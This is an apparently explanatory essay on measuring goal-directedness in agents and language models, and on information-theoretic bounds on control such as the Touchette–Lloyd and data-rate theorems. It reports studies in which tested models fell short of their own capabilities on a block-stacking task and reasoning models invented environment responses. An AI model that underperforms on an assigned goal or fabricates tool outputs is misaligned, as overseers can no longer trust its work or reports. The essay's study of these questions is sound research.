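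One experiment made policies worse by replacing a growing share of their actions with random ones. MEG for the environment's own reward fell from 2.4 when 10 per cent of actions were random to 0.20 at 50 per cent and 0.008 at 90 per cent. The scores were higher when a small neural network was used to find the utility function that best explained the behaviour, but they also fell, from 26.1 to 2.9 and then 0.09.

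In the other experiment, they kept the policies optimal and made the task easier by enlarging the goal.

| Goal squares | MEG for the true reward | MEG for the best utility function found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the true reward drops by about half as the goal grows, although it rises slightly at the last step. MacDermott and colleagues explain that doing well is weaker evidence of deliberate optimisation when more policies do well. The other score stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts its path better than the true reward does.

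The search can get stuck before reaching the best utility function, so its results are lower bounds. With one goal square, it found a score of 34.3, but it should have found at least 37.8 if the network could represent the true reward.

The two experiments together also show that MEG can heavily penalise some errors. An optimal policy for a single goal square scored 37.8, while a policy with 10 per cent random actions scored 2.4 on the environment's reward. This is likely because MEG's predictions are based on an agent that makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones. An agent acting at random is as likely to step toward the cliff as to take a harmless detour. So an agent that pursues its goal 90 per cent of the time can receive a small fraction of the top score, depending on how its mistakes are distributed.

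### What a high score can mean

MEG adds up over decisions, so longer tasks allow higher scores. A mouse that makes four separate choices, each with its own piece of cheese, and gets each one right 80 per cent of the time scores about 0.19 per choice, or 0.77 in total. A mouse that makes only one choice and always gets it right scores 0.69. Dividing by the maximum possible score reverses the ranking, giving 0.28 for the first mouse and 1 for the second.

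Which version is better depends on what the number is for. MacDermott and colleagues interpret MEG as the amount of evidence that a policy is goal-directed and not random. Four fairly good choices can provide more evidence than one perfect choice, just as a long run of tosses with slightly too many heads can be stronger evidence of a biased coin than a single head. But the amount of evidence that a policy pursues a goal is different from how strongly it pursues that goal. The version divided by the maximum is probably better for measuring how single-mindedly the mouse pursues cheese, although one perfect choice could easily be an accident.

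A mouse that reliably avoids the cheese scores as high as one that reliably finds it. This makes sense for judging whether the behaviour could be an accident, since a mouse that never touches cheese in a hundred trials is clearly responding to it. The score is less helpful for predicting what will happen next, because a heater with its wires swapped would get the same score as a working one. MacDermott and colleagues mention a simple remedy, making the score negative whenever a policy does worse than chance.

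The choice of variables matters more. If the utility function may depend on the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, which is the triviality problem again. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by measuring goal-directedness toward other variables, such as the state of the environment. They add that measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it produces would be uninformative. But if the observer leaves out the variable the system is actually optimizing, the score may be misleadingly low.

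An example illustrates their warning about nearly identical policies. Two mice stand at a fork. The left path leads to a maze with 20 junctions, each with cheese on one side, and the right path leads to an empty yard. Both mice would pick the cheese at every junction, but one turns left at the fork and the other turns right. The first makes 21 correct choices between two options and scores 21 × 0.69 ≈ 14.6. The second scores at most 0.69, because nothing it does in the yard affects how much cheese it gets. The first score is more than 20 times the second, even though the policies differ only at the fork.

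If we put both mice in the maze, their scores would be equal. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions like this might distinguish true goals from ones that happen to fit the behaviour in one setting, but leave this for future work.

### Is there anything objective to measure?

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. In their view, a score describes only how well a formal model fits a system. They use several variations on the mouse example to show that MEG in particular gives strange results.

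In one variation there is no cheese, so every policy has the same expected utility. The family of predictions then contains only the random policy, and the definition gives every mouse a score of zero. This contradicts Rajcic and Søgaard's conclusion that the definition makes any agent goal-directed toward anything outside its influence. They reason that when every strategy is equally good, wandering at random is indistinguishable from looking for cheese.

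Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge the zero in a footnote, but reply that it is also the highest score any behaviour could get in this case, so it shows only that all behaviours are equally goal-directed. As defined, MEG compares predictions with a random guess, so zero means that the hypothesis about cheese doesn't help predict the mouse's behaviour. The zero maximum would be a problem if MEG were instead a percentage of the best score available in each setting, since that percentage would be 0/0. But a score of zero doesn't show whether the mouse craves cheese or is indifferent to it. MacDermott and colleagues accept this when they say that a lack of evidence for goal-directedness doesn't imply a lack of goal-directedness.

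In another variation, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. The definition still gives zero, because every policy has the same expected utility by assumption. Rajcic and Søgaard think that the proposition about causal influence might not apply here, because we could model the mouse's choices as leading to different states that happen to have the same utility. They are right that the proposition, as stated, covers only models in which no causal path leads from the decision to the utility, but its proof requires only that every policy has the same expected utility. The mouse could get a positive score only if we changed the utility function, for example by making it depend on which side the mouse fell in from.

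Their questions about the content of goals are harder to answer. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. If the maze contains only one kind of cheese, all three hypotheses predict the same behaviour and get the same score. We can separate some of them by swapping the cheese for another kind or feeding the mouse first, but there will always be finer distinctions that nobody has tested. This makes it very hard to say exactly *which* goal a system has, but less hard to say that it reliably pursues something in this family of goals.

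They also point out that MEG assumes a single agent. If two mice compete for the cheese, each one's best move depends on the other's, and a mouse that walks away from the cheese may be bluffing. Analysing such cases requires game theory, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. One could instead treat the second mouse's policy as a fixed part of the first mouse's environment, but the score would then apply only to that opponent, which limits its use for predicting what happens when the opponent changes.

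Rajcic and Søgaard's conclusion is milder than their title suggests. They don't think these measures are fundamentally misguided, and are open to using them as heuristics if researchers state the assumptions clearly. They would prefer to study how goal-directed behaviour develops in simulations with many agents, where observers can look for features such as persistence without first specifying a goal.

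### Agency relative to a frame

Abel and colleagues make a broader argument about agency as a whole. The observer makes one commitment for each of their four conditions, and they call these commitments together a reference frame.

- The boundary. A learning program may use a neural network to process what it observes. We can count the whole network as part of the agent, or only its last few layers, and quantities such as the optimal policy can change with that choice.
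- The source of action. A bird flaps its own wings, while a wall that falls over has been hit by a wrecking ball. Formal methods for telling these cases apart depend on which causal variables the observer puts in the model.
- The goal. Some goal fits any behaviour, even that of a rock rolling downhill, so picking out the meaningful goals takes a further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations.
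- Adaptation. A fixed policy responds differently to different inputs, so it seems adaptive. But it always responds in the same way to the same input, so by another standard it never adapts.

MacDermott and colleagues describe an example of the second kind of dependence. An earlier algorithm for finding agents in causal models gives different answers for two versions of the mouse example that are essentially the same. It finds an agent only if the observer has labelled some variables as "mechanisms". MEG gives both versions the same score. So a better definition can remove some frame-dependence, though MEG still depends on which variables the observer includes.

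Abel and colleagues offer a philosophical argument and leave a formal definition of frames and a proof to later work. Their conclusion seems right if it means that a measurement of agency is incomplete until we say what we measured and against what. It is less convincing if it means that the choice of frame is arbitrary, which is how they often describe it. Speed is also relative to a frame, but people can measure it because physicists have rules for converting it from one frame to another. The strongest argument for Abel and colleagues' view is that nobody has such rules for agency. Changing the variables can move a MEG score from zero to its maximum.

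One reply is that some frames are more useful than others. Abel and colleagues suggest that we might choose frames by their predictive power, in the spirit of Dennett. Someone buying a thermostat also has a natural place to draw the boundary, around the device itself.

Some comparisons also come out the same in many frames. If we redraw the boundary of a heating system to include the furnace or the wiring, a thermostat will still respond to the temperature of the room, while a timer will not. If one system scores higher than another in every frame anyone has reason to use, we can rank them without choosing a frame, much as we could rank controllers when one dominated the other. This gives only a partial order, because the ranking of two systems may depend on the frame.

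A third reply is to test a system by intervening on it. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes such tests to distinguish systems that only appear to have a goal from those with a mechanism that stores and stabilises information about one. These tests would make the third commitment less arbitrary, since a rock has no part that we could change to give it a different destination. Somebody would still have to decide what to change and which responses count.

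### Separating willingness from capability

To measure how hard a system is trying, we need to know what it is capable of. Suppose the mouse always follows its nose, but its sense of smell is right only 80 per cent of the time. An observer who records the true position of the cheese would give the mouse a MEG of 0.19. An observer who records what the mouse smelled would give it 0.69, because following the smell is the single best thing the mouse can do with that information.

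Everitt and colleagues build this into their measure for language models:

goal-directedness = (actual performance − random performance) ÷ (performance with full use of its capabilities − random performance).

The mouse with the poor sense of smell gets (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ (0.8 − 0.5) = 1. A system that acts at random gets 0, and one that does worse than random gets a negative score. A score above 1 means the researchers underestimated the system's capabilities.

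The difficult term is how well the model would perform if it fully used its capabilities, because nobody can observe this directly. Everitt and colleagues estimate it by breaking a task into subtasks and testing each one separately. In their simplest task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm tall. Measurements are typically off by 10 per cent of the height, but the model can take any number of them.

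A separate test measures the model's errors when its only job is to estimate the height of one block. Each of 10,000 simulations then adds errors of this size to the true heights and picks the two blocks that look tallest. The average height of these simulated towers is what the model should achieve if it measures as carefully as it can. For example, if two random blocks average 15 cm combined, the simulated towers average 17 cm and the model's actual towers average 16.5 cm, then the model gains 1.5 cm over random choice when it should gain 2 cm, so its score is 1.5 ÷ 2 = 0.75.

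Three other tasks test different abilities. In one, the model has to decide how to divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal in height as possible. In another, it also has to build the towers, while a random action replaces one in five of its actions and a random Wikipedia excerpt appears with one in five status updates. The last task combines measuring the blocks, planning the towers and building them.

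Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs per task and three, four or five blocks. Most models did not make full use of their capabilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to doing so. All the models took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and then built a suboptimal tower without doing so.

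The measure also separated willingness from performance. GPT-4 and GPT-4o built towers almost perfectly when that was their only task, but did no better than other models when they also had to plan them, so they received lower scores on the measure. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet made mistakes on the same planning and building task but scored very high on the measure, because they did about as well as their separate abilities predicted.

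The researchers tested whether the models were simply getting worse as the conversation grew longer by leading the Gemini models through the subtasks one at a time within a single conversation. The models generally did better than when they had to manage the whole task themselves, so length doesn't fully explain the shortfall. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance somewhat, but it stayed well below its estimated potential.

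The best evidence for a single number is that the models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and in a similar order on a test of persistence, in which a tower of 15 blocks collapsed partway through and the model could rebuild it or give up. If goal-directedness depended entirely on the task, the order would change from task to task. However, all of these tests involved stacking blocks. Everitt and colleagues say that establishing the measure properly would ideally take hundreds of tasks in tens of domains.

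The scores also depend on models trying harder on small subtasks than on large tasks. If a model is equally careless on both, the researchers will mistake its carelessness for a lack of ability and give it a score near 1. They excluded runs that a model did not finish in a reasonable number of steps, which happened occasionally with smaller models. If failing to finish is partly a failure to pursue the goal, excluding these runs raised those models' scores.

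Everitt and colleagues measure only how strongly a model pursues the goal in the prompt. A model trained to give short answers may skip measurements because it is pursuing brevity. The study also excluded models that reason at length before answering, because these models often invented the environment's responses. Developers have since replaced the models it tested, so its method is now more useful than its ranking.

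### Looking inside a model

Another way to find out what a system knows is to examine its internals. Arghal, Chen and colleagues combine this with tests of behaviour in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026). They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, a text map of the entire grid and asked it to move to a goal square one step at a time.

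The share of the agent's steps that were optimal fell from 97 per cent on 7-by-7 grids to 79 per cent on 15-by-15 grids, and from 100 per cent on open grids to 67 per cent in mazes. Reflecting or rotating a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. These changes should not affect how hard the task is, so the result is reassuring for anyone who wants a single score.

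Another test added a key to the grid. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wasted moves were toward the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model has learned to associate keys with progress in games. The success rate without the door was 98.9 per cent, so a score based on success alone would barely have reflected the distraction.

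Arghal and colleagues trained two probes to find out how the model represented the map. A probe is a small classifier, used here to predict the contents of each square from the numbers the model computes internally. The better probe identified about 70 per cent of squares correctly. It recovered walls poorly, but it placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average.

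The researchers then checked the model's moves against the decoded map and found that, on average, 82.5 per cent were optimal there. Among the moves that were wrong on the true map, 58 per cent were optimal on the decoded one. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of the model's failures come from an imprecise picture of the grid and not from weak pursuit of the goal.

The 58 per cent figure probably overstates this. On an open grid, two of the four directions often lead toward the goal, so even an unrelated map would make some wrong moves look right. Overall, the true map accounts for about 87 per cent of the model's moves, slightly more than the decoded maps do. Arghal and colleagues respond that the probe's best guess leaves out the model's uncertainty. When they allow several possible positions for the model and the goal, the decoded maps account for more moves than the true map does.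 But allowing more positions makes more moves count as optimal, so some of that improvement is automatic.

The information that researchers can extract about a model's goal also depends on whether they probe it before or after it reasons. A probe correctly predicted the model's next move 41.5 per cent of the time before reasoning and 66.5 per cent afterwards, while the accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75 to 60 per cent.

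These results are hard to reconcile with an experiment by Rajcic and Søgaard, who trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that classifiers could not predict from a network's weights which task it had learned. They concluded that networks do not encode goals directly. But they used only the fixed weights of very simple networks, while Arghal and colleagues studied what a much larger network computes during a task. The weights may also contain information about the task that these classifiers could not detect.

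A successful probe has the opposite weakness, because it may find information that the network does not use. Arghal and colleagues tested this by replacing some of the model's internal values with values from a grid in which the goal or the model was somewhere else. Replacing values in a single layer, at the positions where the probes had read the map, did not change the model's moves. The moves changed only when they replaced values in every layer at once, and only at the positions that held the map or came just before the answer.

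## How much control does one bit of knowledge buy?

A probe can find information in a controller that the controller never uses, so we can't infer how much it controls from the information inside it. Several theorems instead start from what a controller achieves and derive the least information that its actions must carry about the system. In the best-known theorem, each bit of information allows at most one bit of control, but this limit holds for only one meaning of "control".

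### Ashby's law of requisite variety

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby was a founder of cybernetics, the study of regulation in machines and living things. He stated an early result of this kind in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Ashby called the number of states that an observer can distinguish in a thing its variety. Taking the base-2 logarithm expresses variety in bits, so four states are 2 bits. In the form given in Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety*, his law is

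V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses) − K,

where K is the variety that passive buffering removes.

Suppose a house faces four kinds of night (calm or windy, mild or cold), and each would leave it at a different temperature if the furnace stayed at one setting. If the furnace has only two settings, at least two kinds of night must share a setting, and they will end at different temperatures. The four kinds of night have 2 bits of variety and the furnace settings have 1, so at least 2 − 1 = 1 bit remains in the outcome, which means at least two final temperatures. Insulation that made windy nights the same as calm ones would remove the remaining bit without any action by the furnace. Ashby summarized the principle as "only variety can destroy variety", a line quoted in the Cybernetics Society's archive of his aphorisms.

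A controller can fall far short of the limit the law sets. A furnace that picks between its two settings by tossing a coin has as much variety as one that follows a thermometer. Ashby and Roger Conant later argued, in their "good regulator" theorem, that the best regulator must in some sense model what it regulates. But to measure what the thermometer contributes, we need to replace the number of available responses with the information the responses carry.

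### The Touchette–Lloyd theorem

The physicists Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd made this replacement in a short letter in 2000 and a longer paper in 2004. Let X be the state of the system before the controller acts, A the action and Y the state afterwards. The controller tries to make the final state predictable, so its success is the fall in entropy from X to Y. In *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, the later paper, Touchette and Lloyd prove that

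H(X) − H(Y) ≤ B + I(X;A).

Here I(X;A) is the mutual information between the state and the action, and B is the largest fall in entropy that any blind controller, one that acts without observing the state, could achieve from any starting distribution. If every action sends every state to the same final state, B is large and knowing the initial state can't reduce the entropy any further.

Rearranging the inequality gives H(Y) ≥ H(X) − I(X;A) − B, which has the same form as Ashby's law, with B corresponding to buffering. The mutual information can't exceed the entropy of the actions, so a furnace with two settings uses at most 1 bit per decision, however precise its thermometer is.

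The proof is short:

1. Pick one action, a, and look only at the occasions when the controller chooses it. On those occasions, the controller does exactly what a blind controller that always chose a would do. So the entropy falls by at most B, starting from the distribution of states in which the controller chooses a.
2. Averaging over all the actions gives H(X|A) − H(Y|A) ≤ B, where H(X|A) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, once we know the action.
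3. Knowing the action can't increase the average uncertainty about the final state, so H(Y) ≥ H(Y|A), and therefore H(Y) ≥ H(X|A) − B.
4. The fall in entropy, H(X) − H(Y), is then at most H(X) − H(X|A) + B. The first two terms are the mutual information.

### One bit, with good and bad sensors

Touchette and Lloyd's main example is a single bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The controller can leave it alone or flip it. A blind controller can't reduce the bit's entropy, because the bit is still equally likely to be 0 or 1 after a flip, so B = 0. A controller with a perfect sensor can flip the bit only when it is 1. The bit then always ends at 0, so the controller has used 1 bit of information to remove 1 bit of entropy.

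If the sensor is wrong 10 per cent of the time, so is the final state. Its entropy is about 0.47 bits, so the controller removes about 0.53 bits. The mutual information is also about 0.53 bits, so the controller again removes as much entropy as the theorem allows.

The controller does worse if the bit starts at 0 nine times in ten. The starting entropy is then only 0.47 bits, and with the same sensor and policy the final entropy is also 0.47 bits. The controller's actions carry 0.21 bits of information about the state but remove no entropy. When the sensor reads 1 in this case, the bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so flipping it doesn't help.

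How much a reading reduces entropy depends on the control policy. Suppose a heater can shift a room's temperature by any amount, the room is off target by a normally distributed error, and the thermometer adds independent noise of the same variance. Each reading then carries half a bit of information about the error. If the heater corrects for the whole reading, the remaining error comes entirely from the thermometer's noise and is as large on average as before. If it corrects for half the reading, the variance of the error halves and the entropy falls by half a bit, the most the theorem allows. In Touchette and Lloyd's general rule, the heater corrects for a fraction P/(P + N) of the reading, where P is the variance of the error and N is the variance of the noise.

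### Why the blind controller gets to choose where it starts

The definition of B allows the blind controller any starting distribution, including ones that make its job easy. The inequality would be false if both controllers had to have the same start, though that would be a more natural requirement. *Proof Explained*, a guide to the theorem, gives a counterexample to the same-start version, using a game with five-bit strings. If the controller's string matches the hidden one, the outcome is 00000. Otherwise, the outcome is a random string other than 00000.

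Suppose the hidden string is equally likely to be 10101 or 11111. A controller that can see the string always matches it, so its 1 bit of information removes 1 bit of entropy. The best blind controller guesses one of the two, is wrong half the time, and ends with about 3.48 bits of entropy, 2.48 more than at the start. If we used −2.48 as the value of B, the theorem would limit the sighted controller to removing −2.48 + 1 = −1.48 bits, but it removes 1.

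The correct value of B in this game is 0, which a blind controller achieves when there is only one possible string. With that value, the sighted controller exactly meets the bound. But in the sighted controller's own setting, one bit of information improved the result by 3.48 bits. The one-for-one rate therefore compares a sighted controller with the best blind controller in the setting where blind control works best, and the advantage within a given setting can be much larger.

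The same choice of B limits what an observer can infer from a controller's success. In a gentler version of the game, a wrong guess leaves the string unchanged, and B is 1 bit. *Proof Explained* considers a controller that sees the first four bits of a random string and always guesses that the fifth is 1. This controller reduces the entropy from 5 bits to 2.83, so the theorem implies that it uses at least 2.17 − 1 = 1.17 bits of information, although it actually uses 4.

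An observer can get a better bound on the information the controller uses by changing the setting. If every hidden string ends in 1, the same controller reduces the entropy from 4 bits to 0, and the bound rises to 3 bits. If wrong guesses also produce random strings, as in the harsher game, the bound rises to 4 bits and can't be improved. So a controller's performance in a forgiving setting may greatly understate how much information it uses.

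### Certain to fail

Entropy measures how predictable an outcome is, regardless of whether anyone wants it. In the one-bit example, a sensor that is always wrong removes as much entropy as one that is always right, even though the bit always ends at 1 instead of 0. This makes the theorem useless for some ordinary tasks.

Suppose somebody has to run an errand, and rain and dry weather are equally likely. They can take an umbrella, leave it behind, or stay at home, and they succeed if they go out suitably equipped. If they succeed 99 per cent of the time, it seems obvious that they know something about the weather. The outcome, success or failure, has an entropy of 0.08 bits, so they have removed 0.92 bits of the weather's 1 bit. But somebody who stays at home without looking outside is certain to fail, and so removes the full 1 bit. B is therefore 1 bit, and the theorem only requires the successful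 person to have at least −0.08 bits of information.

For some repair tasks, the theorem gives a valid but weak bound. Suppose a service has six equally likely faults and an engineer has five possible actions, one that fixes either of two faults and four that fix one each. An engineer who always picks the right action removes log₂ 6 ≈ 2.58 bits of uncertainty. But a blind engineer could choose an action that fixes one fault, in a setting where only the other five occur. The repair would always fail, so the outcome would be certain and the engineer would have removed log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits. The theorem therefore implies only that the good engineer uses at least 0.26 bits of information about the fault, although the actual amount is 2.25 bits.

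Replacing entropy with expected utility doesn't fix the problem. A blind controller that can choose its setting would choose one where it is certain to rain, take the umbrella, and get the highest possible utility. The bound would then be the best result any controller could get, with or without information.

### A version for goals

A generalisation from 2026 keeps the starting distribution fixed and gives the controller a goal, expressed as a probability for each outcome. For the errand, the goal is success with probability 1. The goal may also be a spread of outcomes, as for a poker player who should bluff with a certain hand some of the time. The controller's loss measures how far the actual outcomes are from the goal:

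L = Σ G(y) log₂ [G(y) / P(y)],

where G(y) is the probability that the goal gives to outcome y and P(y) is its actual probability. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the outcomes match the goal exactly. If the goal is certain success, it reduces to −log₂ of the chance of success.

The comparison is with a "blurred" copy of the controller, which takes each action as often as the original does but without regard to the state. The theorem is that

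L(blurred copy) − L(controller) ≤ I(X;A) + a correction,

where the correction disappears if the controller meets its goal exactly. The best blind controller does at least as well as the blurred copy, so the inequality also holds with the best blind loss in place of the copy's loss.

When the controller meets its goal exactly, its blurred copy's loss is at most I(X;A). The two differ only in whether the action depends on the state, so the divergence between them over states and actions is exactly I(X;A). Looking only at the outcomes can't make them easier to tell apart, so the divergence between their outcomes is at most I(X;A). This divergence is the copy's loss because the controller's outcomes match the goal.

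On the errand, no blind policy succeeds more than half the time, so the best blind loss is −log₂ ½ = 1 bit. Someone who always succeeds must have the full 1 bit of information about the weather. For the engineer, the best blind policy succeeds a third of the time, which gives a bound of 1.58 bits. The engineer's blurred copy succeeds only two times in nine, which gives 2.17 bits, close to the correct figure of 2.25. The best blind loss is also easier to compute than B, because an iterative method can approximate it to any precision, whereas B requires a search over every possible starting distribution.

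### The price of success

For the errand, we can calculate the least information needed for any given success rate. The second step of the proof still applies to a controller that sometimes fails, and it gives a minimum of 1 bit minus the entropy of the outcome.

| Success rate | Least information (bits) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.03 |
| 80% | 0.28 |
| 90% | 0.53 |
| 99% | 0.92 |
| 100% | 1 |

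A weather forecast with the matching error rate achieves each of these figures, so they are the exact amounts of information needed, not just lower limits. Raising the success rate from 50 to 60 per cent takes 0.03 bits, while raising it from 90 to 100 per cent takes 0.47. Even in a task this simple, how much one more bit improves control depends on how many the controller already has.

Tishby and Polani, in *Information Theory of Decisions and Actions*, extend this calculation to tasks with many steps. Alongside the total reward, they track "information-to-go", the information needed to specify the current and future decisions, and calculate the best trade-off between the two. Their motivation is partly biological: a simple organism can't spare the resources to process much information, so a policy that needs little information and does fairly well may suit it better than the optimal one.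 The result is a curve, and to pick a point on it, someone must decide how much reward a bit is worth.

### The password that unlocks a million bits

John Wentworth, a researcher in agent foundations, once conjectured that observing one more bit lets a system do at most one more bit of optimisation. By optimisation he meant the system's influence on the outcome, not a fall in entropy. Suppose the system receives a randomly chosen goal and then acts. Its influence is how much somebody could learn about the goal from the outcome. A system with no influence produces the same outcomes whatever its goal is.

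The conjecture holds for the controller that flips a bit. If it can't see the bit, it has no influence, because the result is 0 or 1 with equal probability whatever it does. Seeing the bit lets it set the result to 0 or 1 as the goal requires, which is 1 bit of influence.

A password-protected channel is a counterexample to the conjecture. The channel transmits a million-bit message if the sender also supplies the right 50-bit password, and otherwise outputs zero. A sender who doesn't know the password has a 1 in 2⁵⁰ chance of guessing it, so on average about a billionth of a bit gets through. Knowing the password raises the sender's influence to a million bits, so 50 bits of knowledge add nearly a million bits of control, or about 20,000 for each bit.

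A bit of knowledge doesn't always double the influence a system already had. In the earlier example, seeing the bit raised the controller's influence from zero to 1, whereas doubling would have left it at zero.

All of this is consistent with the Touchette–Lloyd theorem. For any particular message, a sender with the password makes the outcome certain, and a sender without it makes the outcome almost certain, since the output is nearly always zero. Their final entropies are therefore almost the same, but they differ in how many outcomes they can choose from.

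The theorem still holds if we change the example so that entropy does fall. Suppose the channel leads to a memory that starts with a million random bits and changes only when someone enters the right password. A controller that knows the password can overwrite the memory with zeros, which removes a million bits of entropy. But B allows the blind controller any starting distribution, including one in which the password is always the same. A blind controller that always enters that password also removes a million bits. B therefore already includes the million bits, and the bound is 1,000,050 bits.

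Small amounts of knowledge about how the world works can have a similar effect, though this may be rare outside systems designed for it, such as locks. For example, the choice of catalyst for the Haber process, which makes ammonia from nitrogen and hydrogen, can be written down in a few bits, and much of the world's fertiliser production depends on it.

The mutual information in the Touchette–Lloyd theorem measures what actions reveal about the state. It doesn't include knowledge of the dynamics, which is built into the policy. *Proof Explained* lists, as a goal for future work, a theorem about policies that model the dynamics. *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) addresses a related question by calculating how much an optimal policy reveals about its environment.

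### How many bits per second to balance a broom

So far, the controller has acted only once. Somebody balancing a broom on their palm has to keep acting, because small errors grow. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (Touchette and Lloyd, 2000) considers a chaotic system, the logistic map xₙ₊₁ = r·xₙ(1 − xₙ). For many values of r, the uncertainty about x grows by an average of λ bits per step. A blind controller can only choose the value of r for which the uncertainty grows most slowly. To stop the growth, a controller therefore needs at least as many bits of information per step as the uncertainty gains at that value of r.

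The longer paper describes a simulation with r = 3.7825. From step 50, the controller adjusted r slightly whenever x came near an unstable resting point at about 0.74, and x stayed there. When the controller switched off at step 150, the chaotic motion returned immediately.

Control theorists have an exact threshold for a simpler system:

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + u(t) + d(t).

Here x is the broom's tilt, u is the controller's correction and d is a disturbance between −D and D. If a is greater than 1, the tilt grows by that factor at each step unless somebody corrects it. Suppose the controller knows only that the tilt lies somewhere in an interval of width w, and then receives a message of R bits. The message can distinguish 2ᴿ cases, so the best it can guarantee is to narrow the interval to w/2ᴿ. The correction moves this interval without narrowing it further. The dynamics then stretch it by a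 factor of a, and the disturbance adds 2D:

new width = a·w/2ᴿ + 2D.

If 2ᴿ is greater than a, the width of the uncertainty settles at 2D/(1 − a/2ᴿ). Otherwise it grows without limit. So the controller needs more than log₂ a bits per step, a result called the data-rate theorem. With a = 3, the threshold is about 1.58 bits. The width settles at 8D with 2-bit messages, but grows by at least half at each step with 1-bit messages.

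Girish Nair and Robin Evans, and separately Sekhar Tatikonda and Sanjoy Mitter, published general versions of the theorem in 2004. For a system that is unstable in several independent directions, the threshold is the sum of the logarithms of their growth factors. If a is between −1 and 1, errors shrink on their own, so no information is needed to keep them bounded. For example, a furnace on a timer can keep a house within some range of temperatures without measuring the temperature. Balancing a broom requires seeing or feeling it, because any tilt grows unless it is corrected.

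Here a single number for information determines only one aspect of control, whether the tilt stays bounded, and only if every message arrives intact. A controller just above the threshold keeps the width finite but very large. At a = 3 and an average of 1.6 bits per step, the formula gives a width of about 200D, and the broom would have fallen long before reaching it.

### When capacity is not enough

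Real channels introduce errors. Shannon defined the capacity of a noisy channel as the highest rate at which a sender can transmit bits with as few errors as desired. A capacity above log₂ a may not be enough for control, because the sender achieves these low error rates by encoding long blocks of bits together, and the receiver may have to wait for the whole block. That delay is acceptable when sending a photograph, but a controller has to correct the broom's fall as it happens.

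Anant Sahai and Sanjoy Mitter showed in 2006 that capacity isn't the right measure for this purpose. A mistake about where the broom was d steps ago has since grown by a factor of aᵈ, and its square by a²ᵈ. The average squared error stays bounded only if the probability of still being wrong about an old bit falls fast enough to outweigh this growth. Sahai and Mitter therefore defined the anytime capacity for a given α as the highest rate of sending bits for which the chance of still being wrong about a bit sent d steps ago falls at least as fast as 2^(−αd). To keep the average squared error bounded, the anytime capacity for α = 2 log₂ a must exceed log₂ a. They proved that this condition is also sufficient, apart from borderline cases, if the sender can see what the controller receives.

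Anytime capacity depends on α, so it isn't a single number. A faster-growing system requires more bits per step and requires each bit to become reliable sooner.

Lost packets make this easy to see. Suppose a wireless sensor sends the exact tilt at every step, to unlimited precision, but the network loses each packet with probability p. When a packet arrives, the controller cancels the tilt completely, leaving only the new disturbance. When the network loses one, the tilt grows by a factor of a. If the disturbances average zero and have variance σ², the average squared tilt follows

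E(t+1) = p·a²·E(t) + σ².

The average squared tilt stays bounded only if p·a² is less than 1. With a = 2 and 20 per cent of packets lost, p·a² = 0.8 and the average squared tilt settles at 5σ². With 30 per cent lost, p·a² = 1.2 and the average grows without bound, even though the data-rate theorem requires barely more than 1 bit per step and each packet carries unlimited bits. More precise packets can't help, because the growth comes from runs of losses. A run of k losses has probability pᵏ but multiplies the squared tilt by a²ᵏ.

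A reliable channel that averages only 1.5 bits per step, by alternating 1-bit and 2-bit messages, would stabilise this broom. So the channel with far less capacity is better if we judge by squared error. If we judge by the average size of the tilt instead, the condition for the lossy channel becomes p·a < 1, and the ranking changes.

| Channel | Bits per step | Squared tilt stays bounded for a below | Size of tilt stays bounded for a below |
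|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 1.5 | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| Exact, loses 30% of packets | Unlimited | 1.83 | 3.33 |

The lossy channel is better for somebody who can tolerate rare, enormous errors, and the reliable one is better for everybody else. Each of the last two columns gives a good scalar for comparing these channels, but they rank the channels differently, and we can't tell from the number of bits which column to use.

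### Is mutual information knowledge?

These theorems measure knowledge as mutual information, which is a broad definition. In his 2021 essay series *The accumulation of knowledge*, Alex Flint argued that knowledge must involve more than mutual information. Light that strikes an ordinary object leaves traces of the object's surroundings, so the object gains mutual information with them without coming to know anything. A computer that turns hours of raw camera footage into a map seems to gain knowledge, but its mutual information with the landscape can't increase, because processing a recording never adds information about what the camera saw.

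The theorems avoid part of this problem because they count only information that shows up in actions, and a rock in the sun takes no actions. But a controller's actions can carry information that makes no difference to its success, as with the sensor that was wrong 10 per cent of the time about a bit that was nearly always 0.

In a 2018 paper, Artemy Kolchinsky and David Wolpert defined semantic information as the information a system has about its environment that is causally necessary for the system to maintain its own existence. To measure it, they imagine scrambling the relationship between the system and its environment while leaving each unchanged on its own, and ask whether the system survives as well as before. This scrambling is very similar to the blurring in the theorem about goals, with survival in place of the goal.

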